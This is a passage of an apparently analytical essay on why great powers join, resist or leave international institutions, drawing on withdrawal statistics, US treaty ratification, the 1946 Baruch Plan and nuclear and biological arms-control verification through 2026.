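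A full veto is also more than the strong state needs. The founders might cut *p* from 0.25 to 0.125 by narrowing what the institution can decide or by requiring a larger majority. The expected loss would then fall to 1 and membership would be worth 5, just enough. Reducing *L* to 4, for instance by limiting the penalties the institution can impose, would have the same effect.

Lipscy and Gruber mainly explain *U*, and sovereignty costs make *L* larger. Mearsheimer would subtract something from *B* for the rival's gains, and Owen would add to *L* the damage that hostile rules might do to a country's system of government. In Ikenberry's account, a strong state that expects its outside option to fall from 5 to 1 may join now on terms worth 4, while it still has enough influence to write the rules.

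The model handles domestic politics badly, because the senators who can block a treaty may value *B* and *L* very differently from the president who signed it. It also treats *p* as known, but a government facing a new kind of institution has to guess *p* and may assume the worst.

### What studies of withdrawal show

Statistical studies can test some of these ideas on many cases. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used news archives and organisations' own records to look for every exit from an international organisation since 1914. They found 488 exits across 198 countries and 534 organisations, about four-fifths of them withdrawals and the rest suspensions. They counted only bodies founded by treaty with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, so the data exclude treaties with no organisation behind them. They then compared countries and organisations statistically and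 studied individual cases in more depth.

The link found between withdrawal and declining power or diverging preferences favours a bargaining explanation, in which countries leave, or threaten to, in the hope of changing the institution. Nationalist and populist governments had no consistent tendency to leave. Most withdrawals did not set off others, but the departure of a powerful state made further ones more likely. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and by 2017 eight other countries had also left. They may have been following Britain's lead or may have shared its complaints.

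Leaving also has drawbacks. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that political-risk firms tend to downgrade countries that leave, that other countries become less likely to sign treaties with them, and that those that leave have less chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The last penalty does not apply to the five permanent members, who never stand for election. Some of the other penalties probably also hurt a great power less, because its partners have fewer alternatives to dealing with it.

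These findings are more about changes in a state's power than about how much power it has. Both middling countries and great powers can decline, so the link between decline and withdrawal does not show that great powers leave more often than other states.

### What the study of American treaties shows

The other large study, Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, covers a single great power. It examines 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average wait of 1.8 years, and the United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the 352. Kelley and Pevehouse used survival models, which estimate how long a treaty waits before it moves to the next stage, for the years 1967 to 2008. They modelled the president's decision to send a treaty separately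 from the Senate's decision to approve it.

One argument is that treaties often stall because they take up time that politicians would rather spend on something else. A few determined opponents can take up days of debate even when they lack the votes to defeat a treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went to the Senate in 1994 and sometimes had the support of more than two-thirds of senators, but it did not get a vote. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States pressed for an international agreement on seafarers' identity documents, and its delegation voted for the text in 2003, but the treaty then stalled in Washington.

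The statistical results mostly support the argument. Presidents were slower to send treaties to the Senate when their party held more seats in Congress, presumably because they had a better chance of passing domestic laws. The raw difference is small, with yearly rates of 0.16 when the president's party had a majority and 0.20 when it did not. In the Senate, treaties took about 40 per cent longer if they needed new domestic legislation. They also moved about 40 per cent more slowly in years without a presidential election, when the Senate has more chance of passing other laws.

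The wait also depended on politics and subject matter. It was nearly 40 per cent longer when the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee was one standard deviation more conservative. It was over fifteen years longer for human rights treaties than for environmental ones, which fits both Moravcsik's argument and the idea that sovereignty costs are highest where outsiders judge how a government treats its own people. The percentages are a safer guide than the estimates in years, which were calculated for a human rights treaty under a Republican president, a slow case to begin with.

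Kelley and Pevehouse did not measure American power or how much control the United States would have over each institution, so their results cannot show whether either matters. Their sample also leaves out treaties that the United States refused to sign, which is where the most determined resistance would appear. Their results do establish that a long delay in the Senate is weak evidence of hostility to an institution's authority. Power may still play a part in the delays, because a country that can manage without most treaties can leave them waiting. The Senate can act quickly. The United States signed agreements to admit new NATO members in March 2003, the president sent them to the Senate in April, and the Senate approved them in May.

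A better test of whether control matters would compare how one government treats many institutions at the same time. The American withdrawals announced in January 2026 come close. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and that only a handful of them, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, were among the 66 bodies it said it would leave. It stayed in the United Nations, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes. This fits the idea that control matters, but those institutions are also among the most useful to the United States.

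## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place its atomic industry under an international authority and eventually to give up the bombs. In return, it wanted every other country to accept the same authority, with no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused. Under the plan it would have lost the power to block punishment, the secrecy of its territory and its chance of building a bomb, so the refusal alone does not show which loss mattered most.

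### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow in December 1945 to propose a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Americans wanted its work to proceed in stages, each building confidence before the next began. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress, explains that the Soviet Union accepted this mainly in exchange for making the Commission answerable to the Security Council on security matters. Most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The order of the stages and the veto both became central disputes in the negotiations that followed.

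Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee on American policy. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, led the committee's board of technical consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The two groups produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the committee sent to the Secretary of State on 17 March 1946.

The consultants began with the fact that producing atomic power and producing a bomb require many of the same steps. If countries ran their own plants and only promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to follow the material from the mine to the finished product and judge what each government intended to do with it. The consultants thought this would take a great many inspectors and that good scientists would not want to do police work. They also expected the presence of so many foreign officials to be "as obnoxious to Americans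 as to any others".

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run everything dangerous, including uranium mines and the reactors that make plutonium. Any country that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to judge its intentions. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run safer activities, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it hard to use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that denaturing was a speculative idea and has not worked out.

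The report proposed no penalties. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the Authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other countries time to respond, if necessary by war. The consultants would also have preferred to leave out a schedule for the transition to international control, because they feared it would write distrust of the Soviet Union into the plan, but members of Acheson's committee insisted on one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

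### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept much of the Acheson–Lilienthal report but weakened its provisions on ownership. Mining executives had told him that an international body could not manage the world's uranium mines, so he proposed giving the Authority "dominion" over raw materials while letting countries or companies continue to run the mines.

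Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences ranging from possessing an atomic bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. The Security Council would decide on the response, and no permanent member could veto it. According to Wu, the Acheson and Lilienthal groups had unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them unworkable, but Truman approved them.

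The proposal reversed American policy. A year earlier the United States had insisted on a veto in the UN Charter because it would not let other countries order its forces into action. Baruch's rule would formally have applied to all five permanent members, but in 1946 the United States could expect to win most votes and the Soviet Union to lose them. Even so, the Senate might have refused a treaty on these terms. The senators who dealt with atomic energy seemed to welcome the plan in June 1946, but two years later the Foreign Relations Committee wrote that all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of armed force.

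Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy their existing bombs within three months. One committee would then study the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make sure that countries kept the agreement.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
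|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns uranium and thorium mines and all dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants, but mines can stay in national or private hands | No international ownership |
| Inspection | Limited, mainly to control raw materials and investigate suspected secret work | Inspection of all licensed activities, with free access for the Authority's staff | A committee would propose methods |
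| Order of steps | Control of raw materials first, American bombs at a later stage with no date | Much the same | Ban and destruction of bombs first, international control afterwards |
| Punishment | No provision | Swift penalties for listed violations | Countries punish offenders under their own laws, and a committee studies sanctions |
| Veto | No provision | No veto over punishment | The veto remains |

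### The vote in the Commission and the later veto

In July Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The Commission then waited for its scientific committee, which reported in the autumn that it had no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical because the committee's information, most of which came from the United States, was incomplete.

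On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but Wu and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, place it in the Commission. The Department of Energy dates it to 31 December, the day the report went to the Security Council. The location matters because the Soviet Union had no veto in the Commission.

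The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. On 22 June 1948, the Council voted 9 to 2 for a resolution approving the Commission's three reports, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. American officials had expected the veto. In a telegram sent before the debate, *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*, the State Department told the American delegation to draw the world's attention to the Soviet refusal. If the Soviet Union voted yes, the Council was to adjourn until Washington sent further instructions.

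Even without that veto, the Soviet Union could have kept the plan from taking effect on its territory by refusing to sign the treaty it required. The veto that Baruch wanted to abolish would have mattered only after the treaty was in force, when the Council had to decide how to punish a violation.

### Who could stop the transition

The American plan gave the United States a way to stop the process without using a formal veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The Authority would begin by surveying and taking control of raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits at the start. The United States would hand over its plants and secrets in later stages and give up its bombs only when the safeguards were working. It never said exactly when that would be or when it would stop making bombs. If the United States decided during an early stage that the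 Soviet Union was acting in bad faith, it could halt the process and keep its bombs and factories.

The Commission's report of December 1946 proposed that the Commission decide when each stage was complete. That would have given the Soviet Union little protection, because ten of the Commission's twelve members had just voted for the American position. The Commission also could not have forced the United States to hand over bombs it had decided to keep.

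Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, argued at the time that the Soviet Union had only two advantages in the negotiations. The Americans did not know how far its atomic research had advanced or how much uranium and thorium it had. In his view, the plan required the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The information also had military value. Some American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and American planners had so little intelligence that they were struggling to choose targets there. In the simple model of joining, the Soviet Union would have had to bear much of *C*, the cost of its own compliance, at the start, and would have received its main benefit, *B*, only at the end, if the United States kept its promise.

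The Americans wanted this order partly because the United States was sending its wartime armies home while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on Acheson's committee, warned that giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm against it.

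Gromyko's plan had the opposite problem, because each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. International control would have required a second agreement, which the Soviet Union admitted nobody could guarantee.

### How much the veto mattered

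Soviet objections to the rest of the American plan were serious enough to suggest that the dispute over the veto was not the real reason the plan failed. Baruch and Gromyko both treated the veto as essential, and Wu counts the dispute among the main obstacles to agreement. In his first reply, Gromyko's only direct comment on the plan was that he opposed removing the veto. But he went on to call international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and to say that the proposed inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but almost nothing that would help to find secret ones.

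The Soviet Union also showed some flexibility on voting, proposing in 1947 that the control body decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Wu, drawing on the former State Department official Bernhard Bechhoefer, suggests that the United States may have missed a chance to bargain and blames Baruch's stubbornness. But Baruch had resigned after the vote of December 1946, so his successors share the responsibility. The offer covered inspection and control, and nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have accepted majority voting on punishment as well.

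Several Americans thought the argument over the veto was irrelevant. The journalist Walter Lippmann and Acheson argued that if the control system broke down, so would cooperation in the United Nations. Wallace added that if a country violated the treaty, the others would be free to take whatever action they thought necessary, including war. The American delegation had also suggested in a memorandum that the treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" in the UN Charter's article on self-defence to include some preparations for an atomic attack. Countries could then have responded without waiting for the Security Council, where they might face a veto.

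Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction was the threat of war. This is convincing for a violation by the United States or the Soviet Union, since no UN vote could have made it safe to punish either of them. It is less convincing for a violation by a smaller country under Soviet protection, because a veto could have blocked UN penalties short of war or stopped the Security Council from approving a war. The veto therefore had some value, though less than either delegation claimed.

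The Soviet Union may have defended the veto so firmly because it expected to be outvoted on everything else. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, wrote in 1946 that any international control organisation would probably be American in reality. Keeping a veto over punishment would not have removed that worry, because the Authority would still have run mines and reactors on Soviet territory.

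### Stalin's bomb and the American monopoly

Stalin launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In cables described by the Wilson Center, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported on 7 November 1946 that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they contained nothing about international control. Molotov suggested calling for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union would have its veto. Stalin approved two days later.

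The cables show that Soviet leaders took the negotiations seriously, but not that they wanted an agreement. Holloway argues that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch's plan while offering a coherent alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned his own bomb programme, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep American atomic weapons too. A recollection this late is weak evidence by itself, but the early start of the Soviet bomb programme supports it.

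It is harder to say how much the Americans wanted to keep their monopoly. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, an approved international agreement would override conflicting parts of the Act. But the Act also banned sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. The United States also tested atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific, less than a month after Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up any hope it had in international control and was negotiating only for propaganda.

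Many officials also thought they had plenty of time. Groves guessed that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, while Bush and his colleague James Conant estimated three or four. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to compromise. The Soviet Union also had less reason to accept American terms, because it knew more about its own progress.

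Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union made agreement harder. In early 1946 Canada uncovered a spy ring that had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union, and the Americans and Soviets were quarrelling over Iran and eastern Europe. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". If Sobolev described his government's policy accurately, no change to the voting rules would have secured Soviet agreement.

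Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the case for lessons about governing AI, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to prevent agreement. They doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and neither leadership was committed to a deal that the other could accept. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. Wu, however, says it is hard to know whether changing one or several factors would have altered the result.

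The evidence favours Zaidi and Dafoe, although they acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Stalin's determination to have a bomb would probably have been enough to defeat the plan, so we cannot tell from this case whether a Soviet Union that was not already building a bomb would have accepted outside control with a veto and a fairer order of steps.

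## Nuclear and other arms agreements that great powers accepted, refused or left

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments gave up the idea of an international body that would own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. They settled for inspections, which apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals through separate treaties that let each side check the other's compliance and gave no outside body any authority.

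### The International Atomic Energy Agency

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect nuclear material from the countries that had it and distribute it for peaceful use. The agency, the IAEA, was founded in 1957. It distributed little material, because countries mostly bought directly from suppliers. Its other task, checking that civilian material did not end up in weapons, became more important.

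The Agency can inspect a member country only if its government agrees, either as a condition of the Agency's help or in a separate agreement. Inspectors measure nuclear material, compare the results with the plant's records, and use cameras and seals to check whether any material has been moved between visits. A government can reject individual inspectors. If a country breaks its agreement, the Board of Governors can report it to the Security Council and cut off the Agency's help, but it can do little more.

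### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required most countries to accept inspection. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. All other parties promise not to acquire them and to accept inspection, in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

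West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets while American and British firms went uninspected. To reassure them, President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to let the Agency inspect American civilian plants, and Britain made a similar offer. The other three nuclear-weapon states later made agreements too. Under these "voluntary offers", the Agency inspects only a few of the sites that a government lists. The American agreement excludes anything of direct importance to national security, and the United States can remove sites from its list. The treaty allows nuclear-weapon states to make bombs, and these inspections cannot show whether they are doing so.

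Even so, France and China did not join until 1992. The treaty would have required very little of them, but the United States and the Soviet Union had written most of it, and China denounced it for years as a way to protect the superpowers' monopoly. An exemption was evidently not enough to persuade two great powers that had not shaped the terms.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the main obligation of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to the other parties. It commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and gives nobody the authority to decide whether a country has done enough. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised unanimously that countries must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but its advice is not binding.

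In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed countries at the International Court of Justice, seeking a binding judgment. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six did not consent, so the cases against them never began. In 2016 the judges split 8 to 8 on the British case, and the president's casting vote ended it on the ground that there had been no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed. No court has ruled on whether any of the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept its promise to negotiate disarmament.

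### Treaties between Washington and Moscow

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreements to limit long-range missiles and missile defences. They wrote the terms themselves. Each side checked the other mainly with satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. A commission of the two governments dealt with complaints, so neither could be outvoted. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that governments seek military advantage from arms control as well as disarmament and stability, and that President Nixon pursued several of these aims at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

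Later treaties added inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of land-based missiles and stationed inspectors from each country outside a missile factory in the other. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post.

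The US Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 and New START by 71 to 26. American politicians were therefore willing to let officers from their main rival into missile bases, as long as Americans got the same access in return and no third party judged the results. This counts against the idea that states see any foreign inspection as an unacceptable loss of sovereignty, but it fits the narrower idea that they object to an outsider making the final decision.

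Great powers have left these treaties too. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences, and the next day Russia abandoned START II, which had never taken effect. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Outside authority cannot explain these departures, because none of the treaties gave an outside body authority over its members. In each case a government decided that it would be better off without the limits, or that the other side was no longer keeping them.

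The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, blames the failure of arms agreements on the other side's hostile aims. It argues that hostile states will not limit the weapons they most need, and that Washington is slow to act when they cheat because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States first publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 and stayed in for another five years. But the treaty had by then removed well over two thousand missiles, so hostility in the 1980s had not ruled out a useful agreement.

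### What inspectors might learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons because it is hard to check for cheating without exposing military secrets. Two rivals could often save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons, and each could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help their own side attack or gain an advantage, while lighter inspection may let the inspected country cheat.

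Their model gives the first half of this problem a precise form. Suppose a country considers building a forbidden weapon in secret. Let *s* be the chance that it succeeds in a given period, *d* the chance that its rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *k* the cost of trying. Let *G* be what both sides together gain from the deal, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for honesty. *W* is how much better off the country would be with the new weapon than if its rival had caught and punished it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal can hold only if

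[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)]*G* ≥ *sW* − *k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the country finishes the weapon and everybody knows about it or because the rival finds the programme first. The right side is the expected net benefit of cheating. With invented values of *s* = 0.2, *G* = 10, *W* = 30 and *k* = 1, the right side is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. If satellites and spies would detect 10 per cent of unfinished programmes, the left side is only 0.28 × 10 = 2.8, and the country cheats. If inspections raised detection to 50 per cent, the left side would rise to 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the country would comply.

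In the example, inspections changed only the chance of detection, but in practice they may also show a rival where to aim. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a security condition, which requires that the inspecting side still prefer the deal to using what it has learned. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both conditions, and then neither side could trust any deal.

The historical cases cover arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspectors. British ministers opposed inspection partly because they feared it would show how few military supplies Britain had and make France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. These worries appear in internal cabinet papers, which makes them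 more believable than a public excuse would be.

The INF negotiations show that redesigning inspections can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile-related sites. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have learned about stealth technology and other secrets. The later proposal gave inspectors access to one production site, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Some cheating would have been possible, but both governments thought the risk acceptable.

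Domestic politics probably mattered too. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals willing to try arms control, and that rivals who expect deception then ask for intensive checks. The INF Treaty followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, so it is hard to say how much of the Soviet change of mind came from the new inspection procedures and how much from the new leader.

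An independent inspectorate could in theory solve the problem by seeing everything and telling the other side only whether the country had complied. But Coe and Vaynman point out that a government may suspect the inspectors of bias or fear that its enemy has placed spies among them. Iraq had good reason for this fear in the 1990s, when the CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams there while the United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein. Iraq obstructed visits to his palaces and to the office that handled his personal security, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. A great power may therefore want a say in who staffs an inspectorate and what happens to its data, even if it does not expect to be outvoted.

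### Telling military from civilian technology

Secrecy causes more difficulty with some technologies than with others. Political scientists compared 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and industry use them. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one thing will also learn about many others.

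| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Best prospects (long-range missiles since the 1970s) | Agreements possible with satellites or restricted inspection (warships, aircraft) |
| **They look alike** | Agreements possible with close inspection (nuclear material) | Worst prospects (cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since the 1950s) |

Long-range rockets moved from one group to another. In 1964 American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets stood on well-known launch pads, and the United States no longer insisted on inspections. Coe and Vaynman give more credit for this to better satellites than to the separation of missiles from space rockets. Both changes happened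 at about the same time and would have helped, so the history doesn't show how much each one mattered.

American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Satellites had acquired more uses in the 1970s, and a spacecraft that could dock with another to repair it could also damage it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a complete ban could not be verified and that close inspection might disclose too much.

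Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than its military importance would suggest, because it has few uses and the plants usually stand apart from other industry. An inspector in a West German reactor, for example, learned little about the West German army. Research comparing technologies on these traits would put AI in the group with the worst prospects for arms control, since its military and civilian systems look alike and both are spreading widely. The same research suggests that governments might do better to agree on how they use such technology than on who may have it. The grouping is not conclusive, because the worst group contains only five technologies and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, although nobody can verify it properly.

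### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It provides for a worldwide network of sensors, and it allows an on-site inspection if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council vote for one. No country can veto an inspection. But the treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, have ratified it, so any one of them can block it by not ratifying.

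The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and one senator voting "present". Ratification needed 67. Opponents said that small tests might escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons. They also said it would be hard to get the 30 votes from member countries needed to inspect a suspected cheat. This last objection was nearly the opposite of Lodge's objection to the League of Nations in 1919, because these opponents thought the international body would be too weak to be useful. Party politics also contributed, since relations between President Clinton and the Republican majority were bad at the time.

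Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000. In October 2023 the lower house of its parliament voted 415 to 0 to revoke the ratification, and Putin signed the law in November, saying that Russia should mirror the American position. No opposition in parliament had forced him to act. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, calls this a withdrawal from the treaty, but Russia remains a signatory and kept its monitoring stations.

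China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it. It says it supports the treaty, and many analysts think it is waiting for the United States to ratify, which it has not done either. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, as AFP reported in NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'*. China's ambassador called American remarks irresponsible and pointed to American threats to resume testing. An on-site inspection might help to settle such a dispute, but nobody can order one until the treaty is in force, which requires both countries to ratify it.

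### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have created an organisation to collect declarations, visit laboratories and investigate suspected violations.

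On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not save it. There was no vote, because the negotiators worked by consensus. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would fail to catch violators and would endanger military and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe almost exactly this problem, in which inspections are too limited to reveal cheating but still intrusive enough to threaten security. A vaccine plant can look like a weapons plant, and companies guard their strains and methods closely.

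The United States also had secret biodefence projects to protect, which *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001. They included work on a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said the work was defensive and legal, but inspectors might have disagreed. The United States would have refused the draft whether it feared losing secrets or receiving an adverse judgment. Other countries had doubts about the draft too, but the American announcement ended the negotiations.

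In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not say who would run the system or whether it would cover American laboratories. It is unclear whether a detailed proposal followed, so the speech is weak evidence that the United States has changed its position since 2001, when it rejected a draft verification protocol. Software might find suspicious patterns in trade records or published research without anyone entering a laboratory. If it needed confidential data from the laboratories themselves, the old objection that verification could expose secrets would apply again.

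### The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons

Many countries without nuclear weapons lost patience with the slow progress on disarmament under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries took part in the negotiations, and none has joined. The United States, Britain and France said they never intended to join because the ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence. These three and Russia had voted against starting negotiations in the General Assembly in 2016, while China had abstained. In 2018 all five declared their opposition to the treaty.

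The treaty has no inspectorate, so it relies on the IAEA to monitor countries without nuclear weapons. Its members are to choose an authority later to oversee the dismantling of any arsenals. The nuclear-armed countries were mainly rejecting the ban itself, since a different voting system would not have persuaded them to give up their weapons. This case therefore provides the least evidence, of those covered here, about resistance to outside authority.

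| Agreement | Who checks | Great powers' record |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA, with limited access in the five nuclear-weapon states | All five joined, France and China only in 1992 |
| INF Treaty | The two parties | United States left in 2019 |
| New START | The two parties | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
| Test-ban treaty | International sensors and inspections | United States and China have not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification |
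| Biological weapons protocol | A proposed new organisation | United States rejected it in 2001 |
| 2017 nuclear ban | IAEA and an authority not yet chosen | None joined |

Great powers in the table seem to accept checks by one another more readily than checks by an international body. The main exception is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors all five accepted. But the agreements also differ in what they limit, so the table cannot show how much the choice of inspectors affected these decisions. New START left the United States and Russia with large arsenals, while the 2017 treaty would eliminate all nuclear weapons.

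### Nuclear agreements in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. Putin had offered to observe those limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump did not accept and called for a new treaty, which his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said had to include China. Russia's account, in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), is that the United States wanted freedom to expand its arsenal quickly. Both explanations could be true, since a government worried about China might also want more warheads.

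China refused to join nuclear talks after the US-Russia treaty lapsed. Its foreign ministry said China's forces were on a completely different scale from the American and Russian ones, according to Prothom Alo's *China rejected calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China has at least 600 warheads and has been adding about 100 a year, while DiNanno predicted it would have more than 1,000 by 2030. TASS's *Demanding that China join disarmament dialogue unfounded* reports that later in February a ministry spokeswoman called the demand for three-way talks "baseless, unfair".

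Terms that would suit the United States, Russia and China are difficult to find. A common ceiling of 1,550 warheads would let China more than double its arsenal, while a freeze would leave it far behind. Inspection would probably be riskier for China, because a country with fewer missiles depends more on an enemy not knowing where they are. Russia wants Britain and France included, but Britain says that talks should concern the three largest arsenals. All of these governments can support arms control in general while insisting on participants who are unlikely to agree.

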